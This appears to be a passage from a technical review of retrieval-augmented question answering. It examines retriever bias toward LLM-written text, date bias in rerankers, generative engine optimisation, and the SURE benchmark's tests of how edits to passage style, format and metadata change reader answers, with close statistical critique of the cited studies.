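A passage full of predictable words has low perplexity, and the rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) built on this, claiming that retrievers based on pre-trained language models overrate low-perplexity documents.

Two studies from 2026 challenge parts of this account. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, pointed out that all the dense retrievers in the original experiment had been trained on MS MARCO. They tested Contriever before that training and found that it ranked human text higher, by 19.9% on SciFact and 17.7% on the Natural Questions collection. After the training, it ranked LLM-generated text higher, with scores of −25.5% and −22.6%. The choice of training text could also shift the preference in either direction.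 On the Natural Questions collection, Contriever scored +96.4% when trained on the human-written passages and −49.7% when trained on Llama 2's rewrites of them.

They also checked whether the passage with lower perplexity got the higher retrieval score. For Contriever on SciFact, this happened in 42.2% of pairs before MS MARCO training and 46.1% after, both below the 50% expected from chance. To measure perplexity with the retriever itself, they attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to its encoder. That layer may fit a retrained encoder badly, so the test probably doesn't rule out an effect of perplexity.

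In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. For the five retrievers whose main training used relevance labels, model-written text had the advantage in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 61. Results for the other eight retrievers were mixed. Huang and colleagues then trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, after which model-written text had the advantage in 38 of 42 combinations, up from 16.

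Both studies describe MS MARCO training as consistently shifting retrievers towards model-written text, but their tables contain exceptions. On the HotpotQA dataset, Contriever began with a strong preference for model-written text, and the training almost removed it. Xion and Nejdl found a similar reduction for the retriever E5 on SciFact, and one version of the retriever AugTriever ended up slightly favouring human text on Natural Questions. A more accurate summary is that MS MARCO training usually leaves a retriever with a moderate preference for model-written text, whatever its initial preference.

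Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' preference for model-written text to training, which reinforces the use of any property that separates relevant passages from the others. In MS MARCO, the passages that annotators marked as relevant have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest, and model-written text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to score passages higher for those properties will also score a model's rewrite higher for them.

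Perplexity alone explains very little, though. Over about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, its correlation with retrieval scores was between −0.033 and −0.021, so it accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation. The vectors provide stronger evidence: the average shift from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one points in a similar direction to the average shift from a human passage to its rewrite, and removing that component from the vectors reduced the bias. The retrievers seem to have learned a broader mixture of surface properties that perplexity only partly captures.

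The rewrites were often shorter than the originals, which could also have explained their higher rankings. But when Huang and colleagues made the rewrites longer than the originals, retrievers trained on relevance labels still ranked them higher. It remains uncertain whether the result holds for newer models, which may write differently from Llama 2 and the 2023 ChatGPT that Dai and colleagues used.

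### Rerankers and publication dates

Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the retriever's results. Reranking may correct the retriever's preference for answers in certain positions. Yu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which rerankers of this kind remained robust wherever the evidence appeared in the passage. However, reranking can also introduce a preference for rewritten text. BM25 ranked human passages above rewritten ones, but after monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100, the rewrites came first about twice as often as the originals.

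Fang and colleagues tested general-purpose language models as rerankers. Each model first ranked 100 passages for each of 129 queries. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of every passage. The top-ranked passage got 1 January 1926, each one below it got a date a year later, and the last got 1 January 2025. Each model then ranked the passages again.

One year corresponds to one place in the first ranking, so the shifts in years are also shifts in rank. The largest shift, 4.78 years for the top ten, means that the new top ten had been on average 4.78 places lower in the first ranking than the old top ten. If the model had sorted purely by date, the shift would have been 90 years.

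The design cannot separate a preference for recent dates from general instability in the rankings. The top ten started with the oldest dates, so any change in its membership makes it newer. A model whose rankings changed at random whenever someone added text would also produce a newer top and an older bottom, which is the pattern that Fang and colleagues report. Partial shuffling would make the second group of ten newer too, because it pulls the average of every group towards the middle of the list. This weakens their argument that the second group could have moved in either direction, yet became newer for every model. A run with the same date on every passage would have separated the two explanations, but they report no such run.

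In their second, more direct experiment, they had four of the models choose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then added a 1980 date to the preferred passage and a 2025 date to the other. The choice reversed in 8.9% of pairs for Qwen2.5-72B and 25.2% for LLaMA3-8B, averaged over queries. This experiment also lacks a control with the dates swapped or identical, and some choices might have reversed under those conditions too. Together, the experiments show that adding dates changes rankings, and they make a preference for recently dated passages plausible, but they don't establish how strong it is.

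### What reaches the reader

The reader receives the whole prompt as one string of tokens, so titles, tags, dates and any menu text that the parser left in the fan site's passage arrive along with the sentence about the card game. A designer can put markers around each passage, but the markers are tokens too, and the reader gets no signal outside the text to show which parts are evidence.

A developer can try ten instructions on a thousand questions and keep the one that works best, but can't test the retrieved passages this way because the next question will bring new ones.

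As Yang and colleagues point out, the web can also contain numerous golden documents for one question, in different styles and formats. Which one arrives depends partly on accidents, such as where a chunk boundary fell or which dataset trained the retriever. If f is the form in which a golden document reaches the reader, the chance of a correct answer from such a document is

P(correct | q) = Σ P(f | q) · P(correct | f, q)

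where the sum runs over the possible forms. The retriever largely determines the first factor and the reader the second. If the reader does equally well with every form, the retriever's preferences for form have no effect on this sum.

Suppose instead that a reader answers correctly from 80% of model-written passages and 70% of human-written ones. If the retriever supplies the model-written version for 60% of questions, accuracy is 76%. If it supplies that version for 40%, accuracy is 74%. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss that the answers to some questions depend on which version the retriever supplies.

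Training the retriever and reader separately leaves such mismatches in place. Relevance labels record whether a passage answers a question, but not whether a particular reader can find the answer in that form. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and generator jointly, so a wrong final answer could lead to adjustments in both. Combining a ready-made retriever with a ready-made reader provides no such correction, so the retriever may regularly select passages in a form that the reader handles badly.

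### Deliberate editing of web pages

The effects described so far arise without anyone exploiting them. But publishers control the form of their own pages, and some edit them to rank higher. Fang and colleagues describe one long-standing practice, making a trivial change to a page to reset its "last updated" date without changing its substance. Generative engine optimisation is the newer practice of editing pages so that AI-written answers will feature them. Its success is usually measured by how prominently an answer features the page, not by whether the answer is correct.

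*C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested such edits across several tasks and subject areas and found most of them largely ineffective, contrary to earlier reports. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, the benchmark used about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a statistically significant improvement, none of them in question answering. At the usual 5% threshold, with no correction for multiple tests, chance alone would produce one to three such results. Several of the edits lowered a page's rank.

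*C-SEO Bench* found that traditional search optimisation, which aims to move a page higher among the sources given to the language model, was significantly more effective than rewording the page to suit the model. Position therefore seems to matter more than wording for a publisher who wants to be seen. This doesn't show that a page's form has no effect on the model's answers, because an edit could change whether an answer is correct without making the page more prominent.

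The benchmark also tested cases where several publishers use the same methods. The gains shrank as more publishers used them, and the competition approached a zero-sum game, in which one page rises only because another falls. Earlier evaluations edited a single page and left its competitors unchanged, which may be one reason their results looked better.

Later work gives more evidence that deliberate editing can succeed. In E-GEO, a study of online shopping described in the survey, ten of 15 simple rewriting rules had no effect or a negative one, but systematically optimised rewriting instructions did better. Some newer systems learn their editing rules from data, and papers on them sometimes report substantial gains. However, their experiments generally fix the candidate documents in advance, so an edited page doesn't have to be retrieved from among millions of others.

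## Evidence from unaltered documents

Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary study on unaltered documents before they edited any passages. To find out whether readers do better with some forms of text than with others, they compared the documents that help a reader most with those that help it least.

### Ranking passages by the probability of the right answer

In one study, researchers retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each NQ-open question and kept only the golden documents, which contain an accepted answer. They assumed that these passages had roughly the same relevant content.

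Marking answers as right or wrong is too coarse for comparing such passages, because the reader may answer correctly from nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues therefore used the oracle score, which is the log-probability that the reader gives to the correct answer:

oracle score = Σ log p(yₜ | P, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here P is the prompt with one passage in it, and yₜ is the answer's t-th token. Suppose that the answer "Lando Calrissian" is two tokens long and that a reader gives them these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

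| Passage | p("Lando") | p("Calrissian" after "Lando") | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.11 − 0.05 = −0.16 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.51 − 0.11 = −0.62 |

Passage A ranks higher because its score is closer to zero. The reader has about an 86% chance of producing the full name from passage A (0.90 × 0.95) and a 54% chance from passage B. A reader that always chose the most likely token would answer correctly from either passage, so marking its answers right or wrong wouldn't reveal the difference. For the same reason, a difference in oracle scores doesn't mean that the answer would change.

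The ranking can also go wrong when a question has several accepted answers, because Yang and colleagues average their scores. Suppose one passage gives two accepted answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, and another passage gives each answer 0.1. The first passage leads to an accepted answer about 90% of the time and the second about 20%. But the second passage ranks higher, because its average score is −2.30 and the first's is −3.51.

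### Five features compared

Yang and colleagues took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring passage for each question, which gave them two sets of 2,658 passages. They compared the sets on five features:

- Readability: the Flesch score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher for text with short sentences and short words.
- Word diversity: the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
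- Parse depth: the number of levels in a sentence's grammatical structure, which grows as phrases nest inside one another.
- Perplexity: how hard the text is for a language model to predict.
- Length: the number of tokens in the passage.

For each feature they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_top(x) − F_bottom(x)|

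F(x) is the share of passages in a set whose value is x or lower. If 60% of one set and 43% of the other have at most 130 tokens, and the gap is no larger at any other length, then D is 0.17. D has no sign, so it doesn't show which set has higher values. As a control, Yang and colleagues ran the same test on two sets of randomly chosen passages.

| Feature | Mistral-7B | Random control | Llama-3.1-8B | Random control |
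|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.068 (p < 0.001) | 0.030 | 0.031 (p = 0.17) | 0.017 |
| Word diversity | 0.076 (p < 0.001) | 0.020 | 0.080 (p < 0.001) | 0.033 |
| Parse depth | 0.064 (p < 0.001) | 0.012 | 0.047 (p = 0.005) | 0.020 |
| Perplexity | 0.072 (p < 0.001) | 0.016 | 0.054 (p < 0.001) | 0.018 |
| Length | 0.171 (p < 0.001) | 0.026 | 0.128 (p < 0.001) | 0.019 |

Length differed most for both models, and none of the control comparisons was statistically significant. Readability did not differ significantly for Llama (p = 0.17), although Yang and colleagues write that the test found a significant difference for every feature. The test statistic for that comparison is about the same as for two random sets in the Mistral control. The error matters because Yang and colleagues cite a bias towards readability-related features as their reason for testing simple and complex rewrites.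 Parse depth is also related to readability and differed for both models, so the choice still has some support.

Most of the differences are small. With sets this large, any statistic above about 0.037 is significant at the 5% level. If the values in each set followed bell curves of equal width, a statistic of 0.07 would mean the two averages were about 0.18 standard deviations apart. For length with Mistral, they would be about 0.43 standard deviations apart. These statistics compare the best and worst passages for each question, so two passages picked at random would probably differ less.

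"Length" is also a slightly misleading name here. Every passage is a block of 100 words, so its token count depends on which words it contains. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name or a long number may take several. The result therefore has more to do with vocabulary than with how readers handle long documents.

### The same answer string with different content

The comparison is evidence about form only if the top and bottom passages give the same information about the question. In *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021) checked by hand whether passages containing the answer string support the answer. They looked at 20 questions from Natural Questions for which at least one of the top three retrieved passages contained the string. In 30% of cases, the passages with the string gave no evidence for the answer.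 With only 20 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%.

One of their examples is the question "who developed the first periodic table with 8 columns", whose accepted answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. A retrieved passage mentions that Mendeleev's work had been published, then explains that John Newlands sorted the known elements into eight groups in 1864. A sensible reader might well answer "Newlands". The passage's oracle score would then be low because of its content, and a clearer style wouldn't raise it.

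Selecting the lowest-scoring passage makes this problem worse. Suppose a question has ten passages containing the answer string, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning the answer only in passing (again an invented figure). Then 89% of such questions would have at least one passing mention, which could easily score lowest. The bottom set probably contains many more of these passages than the top set. Yang and colleagues also searched down to the 100th result, where passing mentions may be more common than in the top three.

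Form and content can also vary together. Asai and colleagues also examined the question of who plays Skyler in the television series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*. One passage lists five actors, including the right one, Paris Berelc, but doesn't answer the question because it doesn't match actors to characters. A list of names is also likely to have more tokens per word and higher perplexity than ordinary prose. If many low-scoring passages are lists like this one, the test will show differences in length and perplexity even if the reader responds only to content.

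The random control can't show whether form or content produced the gap between the top and bottom sets. Two random sets should be alike in both, so the control shows only that the test rarely finds differences where none exist. A better control would compare only passages that human judges had confirmed as evidence for the answer.

The five features are also related to one another, so the five results are not independent evidence. Long sentences lower the Flesch score and tend to have deeper parses, while rare names raise both the number of tokens and the perplexity. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate any single feature this way, and they then edited individual passages while trying to keep the meaning fixed.

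### How well document properties predict good answers

A significant difference between two extreme sets doesn't show how useful a feature is for predicting answers. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, came closer to measuring this, using real web pages. They collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and paragraphs arguing for "yes" or "no". A model read one paragraph from each side and answered using only those two texts. They paired each paragraph with at least five from the other side and presented each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer that the paragraph supported.

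Similarity between the paragraph and the question correlated strongly with win rate for every model except GPT-4. Readability and the number of different words did not correlate with win rate, and perplexity had only a small effect. These weak effects are compatible with Yang and colleagues' results, because a large sample can reveal a difference too small to be of much use for prediction. The tasks also differ, since a win rate measures which side a model takes in a dispute and the oracle score measures the probability of a known correct answer. The models that Wan and colleagues tested, such as LLaMA-2 Chat, are also several generations old.

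Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to predict the quality of Llama-3-8B's answers to questions from Natural Questions when the model was given the top two retrieved passages. They measured quality with F1, a score based on the words that the generated answer shares with an accepted one. They fitted linear regressions on 8,757 questions, adding one group of predictors at a time, and tested them on another 3,610.

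The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual quality. It is 1 when the predicted order of the answers is exactly right and about 0 when the prediction is no better than chance. Each column gives results for one of three ways of retrieving the passages.

| Predictors | BM25 | BM25, then monoT5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of relevance | 0.245 | 0.286 | 0.295 |
| … plus perplexity | 0.282 | 0.304 | 0.309 |
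| … plus readability | 0.295 | 0.307 | 0.308 |
| … plus general document quality | 0.295 | 0.325 | 0.309 |

Adding readability changed the correlation by at most 0.013, and slightly lowered it for E5. Tian and colleagues conclude that measures designed for human readers add only limited value when the reader is a language model. Perplexity helped more, but they measured it with the question in the prompt, so it partly reflects how well a passage fits the question.

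Their own example shows how perplexity is connected to content. For the question "Who won the most MVP awards in the NBA?", a relevant passage begins partway through a sentence, with "the award a record six times", and never names the player. The reader correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" from memory but got the answer wrong when given this passage. They attribute the passage's high perplexity to the missing name. A predictor based on perplexity would in this case be detecting missing information, which isn't a spurious feature.

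These results don't rule out an effect of readability. The regression compares answers to different questions, and some questions are much harder than others, which could hide a modest effect among passages for the same question. Many of the retrieved passages also lack the answer entirely, which favors relevance over any measure of style as a predictor. Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing passages that contain the answer to the same question.

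Tian and colleagues also tried to predict how much retrieval improves an answer over the reader's memory alone. This was harder, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 for the same sets of predictors. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that a trained model could predict the improvement much better. They measured improvement as the logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with retrieval to answer quality without it, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Tian and colleagues'.

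Predictors based on the distribution of retrieval scores mostly reached correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2. A language model trained to make predictions from the question and the top five passages reached up to about 0.5 on NQ-open. Its predictions improved in every configuration when it was also given the reader's answer from memory, and a version given the reader's answers with and without retrieval reached up to 0.79. The text of the passages evidently contains useful information that retrieval scores don't capture. But the model could use both the content and the form of the text, so its success doesn't show which matters.

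### When the model doesn't use the evidence

A model can also give a poor answer from a document it never opened. When a model searches the web itself, it first sees snippets, the short extracts under each search result, and then decides whether to open a page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and replied that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over about five months earlier.

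Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, and gave seven model configurations the same saved search results. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. The models chose when to open a page, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

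A second test deals with this problem. Walters and colleagues gave models 50 claims that named an athlete's former club as the current one. When Gemma-4-31b had to find the athlete's Wikipedia page through search, it accepted 14 of the claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the athlete's page in its prompt, it accepted none. The page was identical in both conditions, so its style and format can't explain the improvement. Researchers studying document form in such a system would need to record which pages the model opened. Otherwise, they could attribute an error to how a page was written when the model never opened it.

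Even with the page in the prompt, Qwen3-8b accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims, down from 16 of 49 when it had to search. To study such failures, Walters and colleagues wrote prompts that stated the old club as a fact and also included a page naming the new one. They estimated how strongly each layer of the model favoured each club. Even when the model answered wrongly, adding the page raised the new club's score, but it lowered the old club's score much less than when the model answered correctly, or not at all.

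These measurements are descriptive, since Walters and colleagues didn't intervene in the network to test the cause. But they suggest another reason a passage might get a low oracle score. Whatever the passage's form, the reader may register the correct answer and still assign more probability to a competing one.

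## Experiments that edit one passage and keep its meaning

An experimenter can separate the effect of a passage's form from that of its content by changing only the form and asking the reader the same question about both versions. Yang and colleagues did this for roughly 100,000 question-passage pairs, using a procedure they call SURE (Spurious Features Robustness Evaluation).

### How SURE builds its pairs

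The procedure runs in this order:

1. Yang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions from NQ-open without any retrieved text, and selected 500 that it answered correctly and 500 that it didn't.
2. For each question, Contriever returned 100 Wikipedia passages, which makes 100,000 cases of one question and one passage.
3. They made edited versions of every passage. Simple rules added the markup and metadata, and reversed or shuffled the sentences. Llama-3.1-70B made the other edits, apart from the self-generated paraphrases.
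4. A language model compared each edited passage with its original, and they discarded pairs whose meanings differed.
5. They also discarded a pair if the edit removed the accepted answer string from a golden passage, or introduced it into a noise passage.

The reader then answered the question once from the original passage and once from the edited one, with the same instruction both times.

The comparison in step 4 is a two-way entailment check, which a pair of texts passes only if each entails the other. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Suppose an edit shortens "Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game" to "Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian". The original entails the shorter version, but not the reverse, because the shorter version doesn't mention the card game. If an edit added a detail instead, the original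 wouldn't entail the edited version.

For this check, the model is prompted to judge whether the first text entails the second, but also to answer "entailment" if the two are paraphrases. Paraphrase is symmetric, so the second check may add less than it appears to. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier human evaluation to support this kind of filter but report none of their own.

Step 5 is there because a paraphrase can cause a correct answer to be scored as wrong. For example, it might shorten "President Roosevelt" to "Roosevelt". A person would accept either, but if the list of accepted answers has only the longer form, a reader model that copies the shorter one is marked wrong.

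The filters removed few of the rule-based edits and many of the rewrites. Of the 100,000 cases, 98,797 remained for metadata, 98,714 for format, 90,838 for sentence order, 84,013 for paraphrases and 79,203 for style. The filters removed a larger share of golden passages than of other passages, because golden passages had to keep their answer string. For the questions classed as known to Mistral, 11,104 golden passages remained in the metadata set and 7,766 in the style set.

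The families therefore cover different sets of passages, and those that survived rewriting seem slightly easier. Mistral answered 73.0% of the known-question cases correctly from the unedited golden passages in the style set, and 70.8% from those in the format set. The pass rate for sentence order, about 91%, looks high given that the edits include full reversal, which can change what a pronoun refers to.

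### Win, lose and robustness rates

Let Y be 1 if the reader's answer contains an accepted string and 0 if it doesn't. For each pair, Yang and colleagues compute

C = Y(original) − Y(edited)

C is 1 if the edit turned a right answer wrong, −1 if it turned a wrong answer right, and 0 if correctness didn't change. The lose rate, win rate and robustness rate are the shares of pairs with those three values. Every pair belongs in one cell of this table, where the letters stand for shares of all the pairs:

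| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | a | lose |
| Wrong before the edit | win | d |

The four shares add up to 1, and robustness is a + d, so

robustness = 1 − win − lose

Accuracy before the edit is a + lose, and accuracy after it is a + win. Subtracting the first from the second gives

accuracy change = win − lose

Robustness depends on the sum of the two rates, and the change in accuracy depends on their difference, so neither determines the other. An edit that makes a hundred correct answers wrong and a hundred wrong answers correct leaves accuracy unchanged.

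Two of Mistral's results on known questions with golden passages show why this matters. One comes from wrapping the passage in HTML tags, and the other from having Llama-3.1-70B paraphrase it.

| | HTML tags | Model paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 11,037 | 9,249 |
| Right both times | 61.51% | 65.90% |
| Right, then wrong (lose) | 9.30% | 5.91% |
| Wrong, then right (win) | 3.67% | 6.47% |
| Wrong both times | 25.52% | 21.72% |
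| Robustness | 87.03% | 87.62% |
| Accuracy before and after | 70.81% → 65.18% | 71.81% → 72.36% |

The robustness rates are almost equal, but the HTML tags broke about 1,026 answers and repaired 405, while the paraphrases broke 547 and repaired 598. The tags therefore lowered accuracy more than the paraphrases did, which the robustness rates don't show. Paraphrasing changed the correctness of about 1,145 answers but had little effect on accuracy, because it repaired about as many answers as it broke.

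Tran noticed the same thing with edits to questions. Swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", hardly changed the accuracy of any tested model, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers.

Some of these changes may be variation between runs, since the reader's output was slightly random and Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs of the same prompt. Such variation could explain part of the 13% of answers that changed under HTML. But it produces wins and losses equally often on average, so it could not explain why losses outnumbered wins by more than two to one.

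### Results for two small readers

The table gives results for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on known questions with golden passages. It has 15 rows for the 13 subtypes because each metadata edit has two versions. All figures are percentages, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Edit | Mistral: lose | Mistral: win | Mistral: robustness | Llama: lose | Llama: win | Llama: robustness |
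|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple style | 7.3 | 7.7 | 85.0 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 83.0 |
| Complex style | 6.1 | 6.5 | 87.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 85.6 |
| LLM-generated paraphrase | 5.9 | 6.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 86.4 |
| Self-generated paraphrase | 6.3 | 6.6 | 87.1 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 85.0 |
| Reversed sentences | 5.4 | 5.2 | 89.3 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 90.8 |
| Shuffled sentences | 4.5 | 3.7 | 91.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 93.2 |
| LLM-ranked sentences | 3.5 | 3.3 | 93.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 93.9 |
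| JSON | 8.0 | 3.5 | 88.5 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 88.3 |
| HTML | 9.3 | 3.7 | 87.0 | 11.9 | 3.7 | 84.5 |
| YAML | 4.8 | 4.4 | 90.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 89.9 |
| Markdown | 4.0 | 3.5 | 92.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 92.2 |
| Date before training cutoff | 2.6 | 2.5 | 94.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 95.8 |
| Date after training cutoff | 2.7 | 2.4 | 94.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 95.9 |
| Wikipedia link | 3.8 | 3.9 | 92.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 93.5 |
| Twitter link | 2.7 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 94.1 |

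Rewriting a passage changed correctness most often. Average robustness with Mistral was about 86% for style and 87% for paraphrases, and with Llama about 84% and 86%. Robustness was higher for changes in format (90% with Mistral and 89% with Llama), sentence order (91% and 93%) and metadata (94% and 95%).

Average robustness represents the style and paraphrase families well but the format family rather poorly, although Yang and colleagues write that robustness is similar within each family. Llama's robustness was 84.5% for HTML and 92.2% for Markdown, and HTML lowered its accuracy by 8.2 points while Markdown raised it by 3.1. Mistral's accuracy fell by 5.6 points with HTML and 4.5 with JSON, but barely changed with YAML and Markdown. HTML and JSON add the most punctuation and tags, though nobody varied the amount of markup to test whether that is why they lower accuracy.

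Llama's gain from Markdown may come from the article's title rather than the format. Every format template includes the title, but the paper doesn't show how the unedited passage was laid out. If the unedited passage lacked the title, a format edit also gave the reader model a clue to the passage's topic.

### Whether some edits help

Yang and colleagues conclude that spurious features can sometimes be beneficial, because wins outnumber losses for several edits. The evidence is uneven. With Mistral, the paraphrases produced 598 wins and 547 losses. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a win or a loss, a gap at least that large would occur about 13% of the time. Gaps as large as those for the other three rewrites with Mistral on known questions would occur by chance even more often.

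Even that calculation is too favourable, because it treats all the pairs as independent. About 23 of the 100 passages for a typical known question were golden, so one question can contribute many related pairs.

Llama's results are stronger. Markdown produced about 571 wins and 243 losses, a gap too large to plausibly be chance, and all four kinds of rewriting raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points. So an edit that preserves meaning can help a reader. But only the Twitter links improved both readers by more than a point, and they seem unsuitable as a general recommendation.

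### A different baseline for metadata

The metadata results need a separate reading because Mistral's accuracy on the "original" passages is 65.0% in the metadata family but 70.8% in the format family, although the two families contain almost the same passages. The 65.0% is nearly identical to Mistral's accuracy after the HTML edit, 65.2%. For known questions with noise passages, the corresponding figures are both 6.83%.

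The metadata tags sit inside an HTML page, so the comparison was almost certainly between HTML pages with and without the tag. This isolates the effect of the tag, but it means that the robustness of 92% to 96% leaves out the effect of the HTML itself. A developer who switched from plain text to HTML pages with dates would face both changes.

Each reader was about equally robust to dates before and after its training cutoff, with a difference of less than 0.1 points. The link to the more reputable site didn't consistently help more. Mistral gained more from the Twitter link, while Llama gained more from the Wikipedia link.

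### Known and unknown questions

Yang and colleagues infer that robustness to spurious features is independent of the model's prior knowledge. For golden passages, robustness rates for known and unknown questions differ by at most 2.4 points for any edit and either reader, while accuracy before any edit differs by 12 to 20 points.

Their own figures suggest otherwise once the starting accuracy comes into the calculation. The lose rate divided by the original accuracy is the share of right answers that an edit breaks. The win rate divided by the original error rate is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. For Mistral:

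| | Known: right answers broken | Known: wrong answers repaired | Unknown: right answers broken | Unknown: wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML tags | 13.1% | 12.6% | 15.7% | 9.1% |
| Model paraphrase | 8.2% | 23.0% | 11.8% | 15.5% |

When the reader could not answer a question before seeing the retrieved documents, an edit was more likely to turn a right answer wrong and less likely to turn a wrong answer right. Both differences appear for all 15 edits and both readers. They roughly cancel in the robustness rate, because these questions had fewer right answers and more wrong ones before the edit.

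One explanation is that the reader model can answer from memory when a passage is awkward to read. Another is that the golden passages for unknown questions are worse. Only about 9% of the passages retrieved for these questions contained the answer string, and those that did might more often mention it in passing without answering the question. The data can't separate these explanations, but similar robustness rates don't establish that knowledge makes no difference.

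### High robustness on noise passages

The study's highest robustness rates are for passages that don't contain the answer. Mistral's robustness on unknown questions with noise passages was at least 98.7% for every edit, but a reader that replied "NO-RES" to everything would score 100%.

The four-cell table shows why these rates are uninformative. The lose rate can't exceed accuracy before the edit, and the win rate can't exceed accuracy after it, so

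robustness ≥ 1 − accuracy before − accuracy after

Llama answered 3.87% of known questions correctly from unedited noise passages and 1.56% after the HTML edit. With accuracy this low, its robustness had to be at least 94.6%, no matter which answers changed. Its measured robustness was 96.9%.

Yet HTML made many of the few correct answers wrong. For Llama, this happened in 2.70% of all pairs, or about 70% of its correct answers. Mistral lost 54% of its correct answers, with a robustness rate of 92.4%. These correct answers must have come mostly from memory, since the passages didn't contain the accepted strings. HTML may have made the readers more likely to reply "NO-RES" instead of answering from memory, but the paper doesn't report how often they gave that reply. Yang and colleagues recognise the general problem and concentrate on golden passages from then on.

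Each golden passage counts once, so a question with 60 golden passages counts 60 times as much as a question with one. Topics that many Wikipedia articles mention therefore dominate the averages. A system that gives its reader only the top five passages would also never use most of the passages in the test.

### Larger models and the SIG_Wiki benchmark

Running every edit on every passage takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues made a smaller benchmark, SIG_Wiki, for testing larger models. It contains 100 pairs for each edit, all with golden passages. According to a footnote, they drew these at random from the pairs on which both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lacked robustness.

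They tested six larger models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. The closed models did well overall, but GPT-4o's robustness was only 89% for the Twitter link. DeepSeek-V3 scored between 93.6% and 96.5% on every family. Qwen2.5-72B ranged from 76.0% for paraphrases to 95.0% for metadata.

These scores are easy to misread as failure rates in ordinary use. Write f for the share of all golden pairs on which both small models changed correctness, r for the larger model's rate of change on those pairs, and r′ for its rate on the rest. Its overall rate of change is

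f · r + (1 − f) · r′

SIG_Wiki estimates r but provides no information about r′. For Qwen2.5-72B and paraphrases, r is 24%. Mistral changed on about 13% of the golden pairs, so f can't be much above 13%, and the pairs that SIG_Wiki represents would add at most about three percentage points to Qwen's overall rate. The benchmark is therefore consistent with a robustness of about 97% or higher, if Qwen never changed on the other pairs, and with a robustness below 90%, if it changed on a tenth of them.

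It does show that much larger models still change some answers after edits of this kind, and it lets researchers compare models on identical pairs. The comparison may not be entirely fair to Mistral-Large and Llama-3.3-70B, because they are related to the two models used to select the pairs, and models from the same developer may tend to fail on the same inputs.

Llama-3.1-8B should score 0% on SIG_Wiki because of how the passages were selected. When Yang and colleagues tested it as a baseline for another experiment, it scored 10.0% on style, 15.5% on paraphrases, 20.0% on sentence order and 24.0% on format. Variation between runs could explain those scores, but the model also scored 94.0% on metadata, about the same as on the unselected passages. Either the metadata pairs came from a different selection or something else went wrong, and Yang and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy.

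GPT-4o's 89% is for the metadata family, so it isn't clear whether the figure describes hard cases or fairly ordinary ones. It also comes from 100 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 94%.

### Web pages from Bing

All of this evidence comes from Wikipedia passages of 100 words. To see whether the effect holds beyond these passages, Yang and colleagues built a second benchmark, SIG_Trivial. They sampled 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and, for each question, three web documents from Bing's search results that contained the answer. They applied the same edits to these longer documents and drew 100 pairs at random for each edit.

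SIG_Trivial uses a random sample instead of known failures, so its scores should be compared with the main results for golden passages, not with the scores from SIG_Wiki.

| | Style | Paraphrase | Sentence order | Format | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Bing documents | 88.0% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 99.0% |
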